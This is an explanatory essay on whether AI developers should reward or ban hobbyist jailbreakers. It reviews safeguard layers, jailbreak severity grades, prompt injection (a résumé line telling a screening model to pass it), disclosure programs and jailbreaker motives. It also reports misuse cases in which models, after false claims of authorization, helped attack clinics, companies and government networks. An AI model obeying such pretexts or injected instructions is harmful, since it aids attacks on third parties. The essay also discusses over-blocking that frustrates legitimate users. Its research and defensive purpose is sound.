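# Should AI developers recruit hobbyist jailbreakers as testers or treat them as adversaries?

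## What is jailbreaking, and how does it differ from red teaming?

Jailbreaking means prompting a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to get past the safeguards that stop it from giving harmful help. Some people do it to commit crimes and some do it for a salary. Many do it as a hobby, for fun, status, curiosity or principle, with no contract and no intention of using the output for harm. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its flaws, usually with the owner's permission, and it can look exactly like jailbreaking on the screen.

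Users began jailbreaking ChatGPT as soon as OpenAI released it in late 2022. Six months later, *White House is working with hackers to 'jailbreak' ChatGPT's safeguards* (O'Brien, 2023) described official red teams, which the companies had authorized, and many hobbyists, who posted funny or disturbing outputs on social media until the companies banned them. Rumman Chowdhury, then organizing a mass public test of chatbots at the hacker convention DEF CON, called this a "scattershot approach" in which a finding went viral and the company might fix the problem if the output was bad enough or the finder influential enough. Whether developers should recruit hobbyists as testers or treat them as adversaries depends partly on what the hobbyists are attacking.

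### How safeguards work

A language model learns from an enormous amount of text, and some of what it learns could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. Developers use several layers of protection to keep that knowledge from users.

Refusal training changes the model itself, teaching it to decline certain requests while still answering neighboring ones. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says ChatGPT should refuse requests for instructions or planning that could enable violence, but should still discuss violence for historical, educational or preventive reasons. This layer has become much stronger. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests on OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That still leaves roughly one request in twelve for the other layers to catch.

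Classifiers are smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers during a conversation and block what looks dangerous. For its biology classifier, Anthropic writes a "constitution", a set of rules separating blocked from allowed content. That line is hard to draw because attackers and defenders often need the same help. A company's engineer and a thief may both want a model to look for security holes in a program. With Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic chose to block many requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin". According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the margin was much larger than in any earlier launch, and the company knew this would frustrate people with legitimate work to do.

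Account monitoring is slower, and it looks at patterns of use as well as single prompts. At OpenAI, automated systems flag suspicious activity, and trained staff then read the flagged conversation in context. If they find a serious violation, the company can close the account, ban the same person's other accounts and try to stop new ones, though the user can appeal. OpenAI's (2026) safety report for GPT-6 Astra also lists milder steps: monitoring the user more closely, blocking more strictly, prompting the user to apply for a program that gives verified professionals wider access, and removing access to the model's most advanced biology or cyber abilities. OpenAI concedes that enforcement against accounts is "a coarse tool" where the same knowledge serves attack and defense. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, and its *Statement on the US government directive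 to suspend access to Fable 5* says the policy has lost it some goodwill.

### Why no model is fully resistant

Both companies admit that these layers will sometimes fail. Anthropic thinks it "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and OpenAI expects that some jailbreaks of the most serious kind will exist for any model built on deep learning, the technique behind all current chatbots. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models in partnership with their developers, reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it found such jailbreaks in every system it tested up to the end of 2025.

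Part of the reason is that a language model accepts any text, and nobody can try every wording in advance. An engineer can usually fix a flaw in ordinary software by rewriting the faulty lines, but a model's behavior comes from its training, and no single line of code produces it. The other part is that making a model stricter also makes it less useful to honest users. A model that refused everything would resist every jailbreak but be useless. In June 2026 Anthropic trained a new classifier to stop one technique that outside researchers had reported. It blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before.

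Developers can make jailbreaks take more time and money to develop. UK AISI compared two models released six months apart. Its expert needed 10 minutes to break the first with a technique that was already public, and more than seven hours to invent a new one for the second. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measured the cost in dollars by running several hundred thousand automated prompts against four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that an attack that cost $58 to develop drew harmful information out of Grok 4.5 in every domain tested. FAR.AI found no comparable jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its method would cost more than $14,000. However, UK AISI did find universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, as Callahan reported in *Every Agent Built on GPT-5.6 Inherited the Ability...*. FAR.AI's figure is therefore best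 read as the cost of one method of attack, and FAR.AI itself warns that withstanding its tests does not certify a model as secure.

If some jailbreaks will always exist, it matters who finds them first. Anthropic's stated aim is for the company and its safety partners to find and fix the major ones before anyone can use them for harm.

### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Jailbreaks vary so much in seriousness that the word alone is not very informative. For example, a school's tutoring chatbot might have safeguards that keep it from doing pupils' homework. As a safety margin, the school has also told it to refuse some requests that are probably fine, such as checking the spelling in a finished essay. A pupil who persuades it to check the spelling has found a minor jailbreak, which gets past only the safety margin. A pupil who finds a wording that makes it write a book report on one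 particular novel, and nothing else, has a narrow jailbreak. A universal jailbreak would be a single technique that gets the chatbot to do any assignment in any subject, and the safeguards would be practically useless once pupils shared it.

Anthropic uses the same three grades for real models. It considers a narrow jailbreak that does unlock something harmful to be usually of low to moderate severity, because the narrowness limits the attacker. It considers a universal jailbreak the most worrying because it unlocks a whole class of harmful requests. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of UK AISI contrasts a model that once said something toxic with a "recipe" that repeatedly yields harmful and accurate information.

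Organizations set different standards for calling a jailbreak universal, so a technique could meet one and fail another. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered its full prize for a single prompt that got answers to all five biosafety questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. FAR.AI requires success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. UK AISI also expects the answers to be nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

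There is no agreed scale of severity either, though Anthropic has drafted one for cyber jailbreaks with feedback from industry partners. It rates a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how much effort a working attack still needs, and how easily others could get the technique. The first factor alone can decide the score. In Anthropic's example, someone jailbreaks a model into finding Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious before anyone else could find the flaw, but it scores zero today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

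By that standard, much of what people call jailbreaking hardly counts. Anthropic does not try to stop users from extracting Claude's system prompt, the standing instructions it gives the model, because it publishes them. OpenAI's public safety bounty excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language or facts anyone could look up. Even experts disagree about the boundary. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic denied that a hacker's technique against Fable 5 was a real jailbreak.

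### The same prompt, with and without permission

Suppose a pupil and a tester hired by the school type the same sentence into the tutoring chatbot and get the same book report. The transcripts are identical, but the pupil and the tester differ in what they were allowed to do, why they did it, and what happens to the result.

Authorized testers usually get better access than hobbyists, who see only the refusal and work with all the enforcement running. OpenAI had four private red-teaming organizations attack GPT-6 Astra through a special interface that showed them which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request. In return, it asked for full records of their attacks so that it could reproduce and fix the problems. UK AISI got more access in an earlier exercise, when OpenAI let it use unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, and the internal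 reasoning of the monitoring systems. OpenAI also switched off some enforcement during the testing.

Purpose is harder to define. The US Department of Justice defines good-faith security research as access "solely" for testing, investigating or correcting a flaw, done in a way meant to avoid harm, with the findings used mainly to improve security. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, extend that definition from security flaws to any unwanted behavior in an AI system. The definition suits academics well enough but fits hobbyists badly, because someone who jailbreaks a chatbot for fun means no harm but is not "solely" testing anything.

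Hired testers and hobbyists also differ in what they do with a jailbreak they find. A hired tester gives it to the developer, while a hobbyist may report it, keep it or post it. That choice affects how severe the jailbreak is under Anthropic's draft scale. The same prompt scores zero for how easily others could obtain it if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and gets the full score if it is already public.

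People in the field use these terms more loosely than this. Longpre and colleagues apply "red teaming" to outsiders' tests of released models, with or without the owner's consent, so a researcher may call work red teaming even though the company's terms prohibit it.

### Prompt injection

Jailbreaking is different from prompt injection, though people often confuse the two. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get around the model's safeguards. In the kind of prompt injection that matters here, the user is the victim of a third party who hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page or an email. Blue41, a security group, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a résumé telling the employer's screening model to pass it. The danger grows as models act on people's behalf, reading their mail and spending their money. On a set of 1,810 such attacks, OpenAI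 estimated that an attacker with 15 tries would succeed 8.5% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on, and 27% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

Jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap, and the security organization OWASP's widely cited list of risks files the first under the second, as the programming site Real Python points out. The distinction still matters because developers reward the two differently. When OpenAI (2026) opened its public Safety Bug Bounty in March, it invited reports of third-party injections that work at least half the time and declared jailbreaks out of scope. An injection has an identifiable victim, so it looks much more like the flaws software companies are used to paying for.

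### The vocabulary of disclosure

Software companies have long dealt with strangers who find flaws in their products, and AI developers have borrowed most of the vocabulary those companies use. A vulnerability disclosure program is an official channel for reporting flaws, with or without payment. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for reports that meet published rules. Both need triage, which is sorting reports into valid, duplicate and worthless, and ranking the valid ones by severity.

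In coordinated disclosure, a person who finds a flaw first reports it privately, then publishes once the owner has fixed it or an agreed embargo has ended. A non-disclosure agreement, or NDA, is a contract that forbids a tester from revealing findings, and it may have no end date. A safe harbor is a promise not to sue, report or ban people who test in good faith and follow stated rules. Longpre and colleagues want AI companies to promise protection from both legal action and account suspension, because researchers who lose their accounts cannot continue their research.

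### Two policies

Developers can treat jailbreakers as rule-breakers. Under its usage policies, OpenAI may prohibit attempts to circumvent its safeguards. A user who breaks a company's usage policy also breaks its terms of service, which the company can enforce by closing the account or going to court. This approach is attractive because it is simple, as the developer doesn't have to work out whether a stranger was joking. A ban also at least slows down people who were serious.

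The alternative is to give jailbreakers permission to look for flaws, a channel for reporting them and a reward. The reasoning is that somebody will find the flaws anyway, so they should have a motive to report them. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak of its biology safeguards to $50,000. Anthropic takes reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 through HackerOne, a company that runs such programs for others.

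Most developers recruit some jailbreakers and treat others as adversaries. OpenAI, for example, excludes jailbreaks from its public bounty, and its biology program admits only accepted applicants who sign an NDA. An accepted applicant can earn $50,000 with a jailbreak prompt, while a hobbyist who never applied might lose their account for using the same one.

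## Who jailbreaks AI models for fun or status, and what do they want?

Most people who try to get past a chatbot's refusal are ordinary users who would probably not call themselves jailbreakers. A much smaller group posts jailbreak prompts online, and a few dozen people have spent months or years on it. An offer that recruits one of these groups may not interest the others.

### The casual majority

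The best estimate of how common this is comes from Grosse and Ebert's *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025). In the summer of 2024, they screened 3,270 adults who closely matched the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity, and analyzed the answers of 906 who used a chatbot at least once a week. Of these, 351 said a chatbot had at some point refused them a task, and 231 of those had tried to get the answer anyway. That is about two thirds of the people who had met a refusal, and just over a quarter of all the regular users. Since about a third of the adults screened used chatbots weekly, nearly one in ten British adults had tried to get around a refusal.

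The count includes some mild behavior, because it covers anyone who reworded a refused question. One respondent was writing a book and wanted a gory scene. Another thought the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request. People named entertainment, testing the chatbot's limits and wanting the information about equally often, and some gave more than one reason. Women made up 42% of the sample but only 26% of those who had tried jailbreaking, though neither gender, age nor technical confidence reliably predicted who would. Grosse and Ebert wonder whether "exploring a new technology" would be a better name for most of this than jailbreaking. If British users are typical, a developer that treated every attempt as hostile would treat about a quarter of its regular users as adversaries.

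Casual users could also succeed, at least against older models. For *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), Yu, Liu and colleagues recruited 92 people through social media and word of mouth and asked each to get a believable fake news story out of GPT-3.5. Half rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking at five out of ten or lower. Participants could try as often as they liked and received a $15 gift card. Most of the novices began by asking directly, which never worked, but many later succeeded with pretexts of their own. The self-described experts did better overall, though nearly all imitated jailbreaks already in circulation. The novices' attempts were more varied and included a type of pretext the researchers had not found when they categorized 448 jailbreak prompts from the internet. Letting half the participants use ChatGPT to help write their prompts made no statistically significant difference.

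The experiment cannot show why people jailbreak when nobody asks them to, since the researchers chose the task and paid the participants. It also tested only one, fairly mild request. Still, it suggests that a developer who invites only recognized experts will miss some original ideas.

### The people who post prompts

Far fewer people share their jailbreaks. For *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts posted on Reddit, Discord and other sites between December 2022 and December 2023. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks, from 803 accounts. About 79% of those accounts shared a jailbreak only once, which Shen and colleagues take as a sign that most of the posters were amateurs. Only 28 accounts shared jailbreaks for more than 100 days, averaging nine each. The most prolific shared 36 over 250 days on three Discord servers, and quickly moved from GPT-3.5 to newer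 models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

The 131 "jailbreak communities" that Shen and colleagues report are clusters of similarly worded prompts, so they do not show how many groups of people there were. Counts of accounts and forum members do not show how many people write jailbreaks either, because one person may run several accounts and most people who follow a forum never post. The Reddit forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members, but the jailbreaks collected from it came from 183 accounts.

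Some posters tried to hide their prompts from developers. One cluster of prompts took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit, and Shen and colleagues found comments in which users asked one another not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection. People who want a jailbreak to keep working have a reason not to report it.

### What committed jailbreakers say about themselves

It is hard to tell from a collection of prompts why people wrote them. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people about why they wrote such prompts. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. The journal *PLOS ONE* published the final version of the paper in January 2025.

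The researchers first approached the people who were most active in online discussions of jailbreaking, then asked each interviewee to suggest others. The group included professors, software engineers, an artist, a penetration tester (someone companies pay to break into their systems) and a person who did inventory at a weed farm. Some worked on corporate red teams, but most of the 28 interviewees attacked models in their own time, mainly because they enjoyed it.

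The researchers used grounded theory, a method for building an explanation from interviews when nobody yet has a clear hypothesis to test. They asked open-ended questions and had people attack a model on a shared screen while explaining what they were doing. They then tagged more than 2,000 passages in nearly 27 hours of recordings and sorted the tags into categories. One interviewee joined them for part of this analysis, which added expertise but made the team less detached from its subject.

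Most of the interviewees jailbroke models for fun. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one of them said. Curiosity was another strong motive, and one person described a kind of trance of trial and error that could last an hour or two. Many also worried about what would happen if nobody tested these models in the open. One wanted the public, and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, to understand that the models would break down against a clever opponent. Several doubted that offensive language was the most serious problem. The harms interviewees mentioned most often were misinformation, automated hacking and attacks on systems built around a language model.

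Many interviewees also mentioned social credit. For one, a former improvisational comedian, publishing a result and playing with the people who responded was part of the game. Interviewees were generally careful not to claim other people's ideas as their own. Some had professional reasons, including one who said, "I want somebody to hire me to do this."

For hobbyists, success often just meant getting the model to obey, while professionals were looking for ways it could fail. Most interviewees kept no orderly record of their prompts or the model's answers, though many thought they should. This matters for recruitment because a developer's staff need to be able to reproduce what a tester reports, and a willing hobbyist may have only a few screenshots to hand over.

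Inie and colleagues conclude that the activity is non-malicious, but their method was unlikely to find malice. They sought out people who shared their jailbreaks openly, and they treated open sharing as part of the definition of red teaming. They also acknowledge that participants were unlikely to confess to a crime. The sample is heavily male, partly because only four of the twelve non-male people they approached agreed to take part.

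The interviews also can't show how common each motive is. Inie and colleagues deliberately avoided exact counts, using "most" for more than 14 people and "many" for seven to 13. They may also have missed some of what motivates ordinary users, who in the British survey cited wanting the refused information as often as fun. That motive hardly comes up in the interviews.

### What has changed since 2023

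The hobby has grown a great deal. One of Inie and colleagues' interviewees thought the active scene consisted of "maybe at most like a dozen people on Twitter". Later, when two leading figures from a Discord server called BASI appeared on the Latent Space podcast episode *Jailbreaking AGI*, the server had 40,000 members, up from a handful of friends in 2023. Most of those members are probably spectators, if the Reddit forum is any guide.

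It is less clear whether jailbreakers have changed where they meet. In Shen and colleagues' data, most jailbreaks came from Reddit and Discord until August 2023, after which more than three quarters came from prompt-sharing websites. *PrompTrend* (2025), which tracked jailbreaks across online communities, traced 42.9% of first sightings to Discord. The two projects may have watched different places, so this does not prove that people moved back. But a developer who looks only at public code repositories will probably see many jailbreaks only after a community has refined them.

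Copying a prompt from a forum also seems to work much less often than it used to. In Shen and colleagues' tests, 55 jailbreaks from the largest clusters got GPT-3.5 to answer forbidden questions 69% of the time on average. In *PrompTrend*, attacks from Discord succeeded 2.8% of the time, compared with 2.1% for Reddit and 1.3% for the code-sharing site GitHub. The two studies' models and test methods differ too much for an exact comparison, but the gap is very large.

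Inventing a new jailbreak has become harder too. In the early interviews, most hobbyists said they spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack. UK AISI's expert later needed more than seven hours to break one well-defended model. Fewer people will spend that long out of idle curiosity. Those who can still break the strongest models are likely to be more skilled than the hobbyists of 2023 and more aware of what their work is worth. However, nobody has shown this directly, and the interviews are now four years old.

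### Pliny the Liberator

One of the best-known jailbreakers goes by Pliny the Liberator, and earlier went by Pliny the Prompter. In May 2024 he published a jailbreak for GPT-4o about four hours after OpenAI introduced the model. He told VentureBeat (2024) that he had been jailbreaking language models for about nine months and had never jailbroken anything before that. He attributed his skill to creativity, practice and spotting patterns, and said it helped to know a bit about many fields.

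His motives were both personal and political. "I intensely dislike when I'm told I can't do something," he said, and he described each new jailbreak as a personal victory over all the researchers and resources on the other side. He also believed in freedom of information and thought that safeguards were largely futile. He thought removing them would make a future conflict between humans and sentient AI less likely.

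He also defended jailbreaking as a safety measure, arguing that it was the best chance of finding and patching harmful flaws before they got out of hand. This is in tension with the belief that safeguards are futile. A developer might therefore agree with him that finding flaws is valuable but disagree about what to do next.

He said that some developers had contacted him and were impressed by his work. None had banned him at that point, though he had received warnings. He earned his living from contract work that included some red teaming, so he was already being paid to test models while also breaking developers' rules.

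Pliny now leads BT6, which Latent Space describes as a collective of 28 hackers who admit new members based on skill and integrity. The group wants AI security research done openly and has little interest in work whose data it cannot publish. Pliny and his colleague John V, who helps run both BT6 and the Discord server, have turned down work for large companies.

Pliny also did not take part in a $30,000 bounty that Anthropic offered for breaking one of its safeguards. He complained of interface bugs, faulty judging and changing criteria for success, and he wanted the challenge data to be open to everyone. This is only his side of the dispute, but he has accepted money for red teaming, so he seems to object to closed results and rules he considers unfair rather than to being paid. An NDA like the one OpenAI requires for its biology bounty would presumably put him off even if the bounty were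 much larger.

### Which offers might work

Pliny has several motives, so the six types below classify motives rather than people, and a single jailbreaker may fit three or four of them. None of the researchers above offered jailbreakers different rewards and compared the results, so the matches between motives and offers are inferences from what jailbreakers have said and done.

People who enjoy the puzzle probably want access most. A developer could offer them a difficult new target, quick feedback on each attempt and a promise not to ban them for trying. Cash might be welcome but seems unlikely to be decisive, since many of the early interviewees did this for nothing. A long application form would be a poor way to attract people who start on a whim. They may also lose interest once a jailbreak works, so reporting it would have to take very little effort.

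Public credit is the natural offer to jailbreakers who want status. It could be a named acknowledgement, a place on a leaderboard or permission to post the finding after the developer has fixed it. Careful attribution would matter because members of this community dislike taking credit for each other's work. A private thank-you would do little for them, and an NDA with no end date would prevent them from ever publishing the finding. A large enough payment might make up for that, but nobody has measured how large.

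People who jailbreak for ideological reasons are harder to accommodate, partly because they don't all share the same beliefs. Some mainly want openness, and permission to publish their methods and data might win them over where a larger prize would not. Others think models should not have safeguards at all. No reward is likely to make them want to help strengthen those safeguards, but they might still agree to warn a developer before they publish.

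Money should attract people who treat jailbreaking as work, provided that the prize covers the effort and the developer pays reliably. As a rough guide, FAR.AI estimates that finding a jailbreak in the strongest models costs more than $14,000. A $1,000 prize would look poor next to that, especially if a participant could work for weeks and win nothing. Credit alone would provide no income, but a contract or a job interview could be worth more than a single prize to someone who hopes to make a career of jailbreaking.

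Someone who jailbreaks out of concern about safety wants the flaw fixed, or at least wants people to know about it. The most useful offer is probably a reporting channel where a knowledgeable person replies and explains what the developer will do. Deeper access would also help, because the tester could check whether a fix works. Cash is unlikely to satisfy them if the developer ignores the report. They may also refuse an NDA, since it could stop them from warning the public about a flaw the developer hasn't fixed.

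The last type wants unrestricted use, whether to get a violent scene for a novel or information that the model wrongly treats as dangerous. They may well be the largest group among casual users, and they are the least suited to a bounty, because reporting a jailbreak means losing it. Offering credit or permission to publish has the same drawback. A product that refuses less often might work, for instance one with looser rules for fiction or wider access for verified professionals. This would remove their reason to jailbreak, though it would not turn them into testers. It would also do nothing about people who want help that no developer should give.

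## How much harm do jailbreaks do, and can a developer tell hobbyists from abusers?

Criminals and terrorists have used jailbroken models in real attacks, which is the best reason to treat jailbreakers as adversaries. How far this applies to hobbyists depends partly on where the attackers got their jailbreaks. In most of the cases below, the attackers either made up a simple pretext or used a technique whose source hasn't been identified.

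### Documented misuse

The most alarming reports concern Boko Haram, a jihadist group in northeast Nigeria. Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, they described using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots to design explosives, troubleshoot weapons and review attacks. Foreign jihadists, some of them linked to Islamic State, taught selected commanders how to jailbreak the models. Between 30 and 50 people attended one training session. If a model still refused, trained members could ask the trainers for help or switch accounts.

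Boko Haram therefore got its jailbreaks from other jihadists. The trainers may have learned them from hobbyists' posts, but the source is unknown. Juelich did not measure how much the chatbots improved the group's attacks, or test whether the same tactics would defeat the latest safeguards. But former members told her about more powerful explosives and better coordinated attacks, so the harm was probably real.

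Russian-speaking cybercriminals seem to have done their jailbreaking mostly on their own. One of them, known as "bandcampro", used a jailbroken version of Google's Gemini agent to control eight computers inside a dental clinic and get into its database. He told the agent that he was an authorized penetration tester, according to Help Net Security's *Russian cybercriminal used jailbroken Gemini CLI to rebuild botnet infrastructure* (2026). Another group used the coding assistant Cursor to help break into a Belgian chemical company and at least six other firms, according to Satter's *Russian-speaking cybercriminals used SpaceX's Cursor AI tool to hack seven companies* (2026). eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says* (2026) adds that the group repeatedly told the agent they were running legitimate security tests.

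Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* describes a third criminal, who goes by Trim. On March 31 he posted a tutorial on a Russian-language forum with six methods for getting past Claude Opus's safeguards, and by June 21 he was selling an attack tool built on those methods.

Most criminals may not need anything as elaborate as a tutorial. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* examined prompt logs that criminals had accidentally left exposed online and found no sophisticated jailbreaks. Usually the criminal just claimed to have permission, and the model complied. Their results depended largely on the skill they already had. Novices could build malicious tools that worked to some extent, while experts built very effective ones. The logs come from people careless enough to expose them, who may not be typical of the most capable attackers.

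In other cases the source of the jailbreak is unclear. *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an agent built on the Chinese model DeepSeek. *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a report that Claude first warned an attacker about malicious intent, then carried out thousands of commands on government networks. That attacker may have succeeded through persistence alone.

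Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers the most notable cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In its cyber cases, stolen access is much more prominent than clever prompts. One hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political organizations entirely on API keys (codes that give software access to a model) stolen from Anthropic's customers, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets.

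The report's five biology cases are more ambiguous. They involve working scientists whose research could support either medicine or weapons, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. The scientists mostly got what they wanted without a jailbreak. One platform used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse, and one researcher used Anthropic's weakest models. In the other three cases, the classifier allowed most of the work because it was not designed to block it.

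Some harm that people blame on jailbreaks comes from weak safeguards. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article published by West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, describes a test of 27 models by the organization Tech Against Terrorism. The testers used no jailbreaks and asked each question only once, yet about a third of nearly 2,500 answers gave real help with terrorism beyond what a web search would return. *Guardrails Under Test* also counts more than 30 real plots or attacks that involved help from AI, linked to more than 70 deaths. That count covers any operational help from AI, so it doesn't measure how many deaths involved jailbreaks.

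Hobbyists are among the top producers and distributors of jailbreak prompts, according to *Blind Compliance* (2026). However, none of these cases has been clearly traced to a hobbyist's prompt. This is only weak evidence that hobbyists played no part, because investigators rarely learn what an attacker read beforehand.

### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

In *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, Microsoft accuses a network it calls Storm-2139 of breaking into customers' AI service accounts with login credentials collected from public websites. Microsoft says members then altered what the services could do and resold access, with detailed instructions for making illicit content. Buyers made sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

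Microsoft divides the network into creators who built the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them, and users. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the defendants generated thousands of harmful images and accuses four of the users of making intimate images of celebrities. Three other users did not appear to have made anything that broke Microsoft's terms, but Microsoft still sued them for using the network's stolen access.

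Microsoft's complaint makes federal claims of computer fraud, bypassing technical protections on copyrighted work, trademark violations and racketeering. It also makes claims under Virginia law for trespass to chattels (interfering with someone else's property) and interference with contracts. Microsoft is seeking damages and a court order to stop the conduct.

Microsoft filed the suit in December 2024 against ten unnamed people, and the court let it seize a website central to the operation. When the filings became public in January 2025, some members blamed one another in emails to Microsoft's lawyers, and others posted the lawyers' personal information online. In February, Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It dropped its claims against a person in Illinois to avoid complicating a possible criminal case, but kept the right to refile them. It was also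 preparing criminal referrals.

Microsoft considers the members' reaction a sign of deterrence. The infighting suggests that they were frightened, but it does not show how many stopped. The court's early orders were also not a finding of liability, so the account of what the defendants did still comes from Microsoft.

The table compares the alleged scheme with what a typical hobbyist does.

| Act | Storm-2139, according to Microsoft | A typical hobbyist |
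|---|---|---|
| Getting access | Used credentials stolen from customers | Uses their own account |
| Evading safeguards | Built custom software for the purpose | Writes prompts |
| Sharing the method | Gave buyers tools and detailed instructions | Keeps the prompt, reports it or posts it |
| Making money | Sold access, often at several price levels | Usually earns nothing |
| Using the output | Made sexual images of real people | Enjoys the result or posts a screenshot |
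| Harming others | Harmed the people pictured and the customers whose accounts it used | Usually harms nobody directly |

Hobbyists and abusers both evade safeguards and sometimes share their methods, so those acts alone would not distinguish Storm-2139 from many people on a jailbreaking forum. Storm-2139 looks like organized crime because it involved stolen credentials, sales and sexual images of real people. A hobbyist can still drift into abuse, for instance by accepting a free key without asking whose it is. The three users who apparently made nothing objectionable may have been hobbyists of this kind.

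### Do public jailbreaks arm criminals?

A hobbyist who means no harm can still help an abuser. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, warn that if someone posts a powerful jailbreak on social media, others could use it to extract dangerous information before the developer fixes it. Antipov (2026), in *Кому Claude, а кому — соучастник*, reported that other cybercriminals had begun testing and spreading the method in Trim's tutorial. Trim was a criminal writing for criminals, but a hobbyist's tutorial could spread in the same way.

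Old jailbreaks can also be reused in new ones. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. A hobbyist's post may therefore do some harm even after the original prompt stops working.

Defenders of public jailbreaking can reply that most jailbreaks don't last. Developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, and a public post is one way they learn. Defenders can also cite Stevens, who in *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt* describes the early jailbreaks in circulation as largely unverified and often useless.

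This reply assumes that the developer is paying attention. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced step-by-step guidance for a massively destructive chemical weapon, and got only an automated response. Similarly, Digital Watch's *Experts urge stronger safeguards as jailbroken chatbots leak illegal data* reports that when researchers notified several AI providers, some called the problem out of scope for their bug bounties and others never answered.

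Even a fast fix to a jailbreak may come too late for biological weapons, because it cannot take back instructions that someone has already saved. A cyberattack can also finish before the fix arrives. In one case in Anthropic's report, an attacker went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours, so a jailbreak fix that took a day would have been too late.

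Another reply is that capable abusers don't need hobbyists. The Russian cases and the Cisco Talos logs support this, at least for models that accept a simple claim of permission. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, also published an account of tests in which ordinary conversation often produced dangerous answers.

The reply is weaker for well-defended models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or its more powerful Mythos models, which have stricter safeguards than the models the criminals used. Even UK AISI's expert needed hours to invent a jailbreak for a well-defended model, so publishing one gives criminals something many of them could not easily make.

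People who want to misuse a model can't always jailbreak it themselves. Boko Haram's fighters needed trainers, and Storm-2139's customers paid for tools. In one of Anthropic's biology cases, virologists relied on a platform whose developer dealt with Claude's refusals for them. A published universal jailbreak could get past a model's refusals for anyone who has biological expertise but isn't good at prompting.

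The last reply is that abusers can get the same help elsewhere. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards. In the Tech Against Terrorism test, two models with deliberately removed safeguards complied with 89% and 100% of harmful requests. When a model refused, one criminal in the Cisco Talos logs switched to an uncensored one. "We are only as strong as the weakest one," Juelich said of AI companies in the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026).

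This reply is fairly convincing for scams, basic malware and much of the everyday advice that Boko Haram wanted. It fails where the best models are much better than the alternatives. In a joint test by UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Chinese model Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step cyberattack, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American systems. Jailbreaking one of those systems would therefore give an attacker more help with such an attack than Kimi K3 could.

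The gap matters in biology too. A researcher described in Anthropic's report planned experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals, and the classifiers limited the work to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that those models gave mainly clerical help, much less than its stronger models could have given. A jailbreak of the stronger models would have removed that protection. The protection may not last, because Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 and open models will presumably keep improving.

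A biology jailbreak need not lead to an attack. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) points out that knowledge has rarely been the only obstacle to building biological weapons. Attackers also need materials, organization and the will to kill indiscriminately, and the paper notes that terrorists who depend on local support risk losing it. But some practical obstacles may be shrinking. UK AISI found that models are now up to 90% better than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Since a single success could kill a great many people, a developer has good reason to keep universal biology jailbreaks private even if most would never lead to harm.

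### Signals that separate hobbyists from abusers

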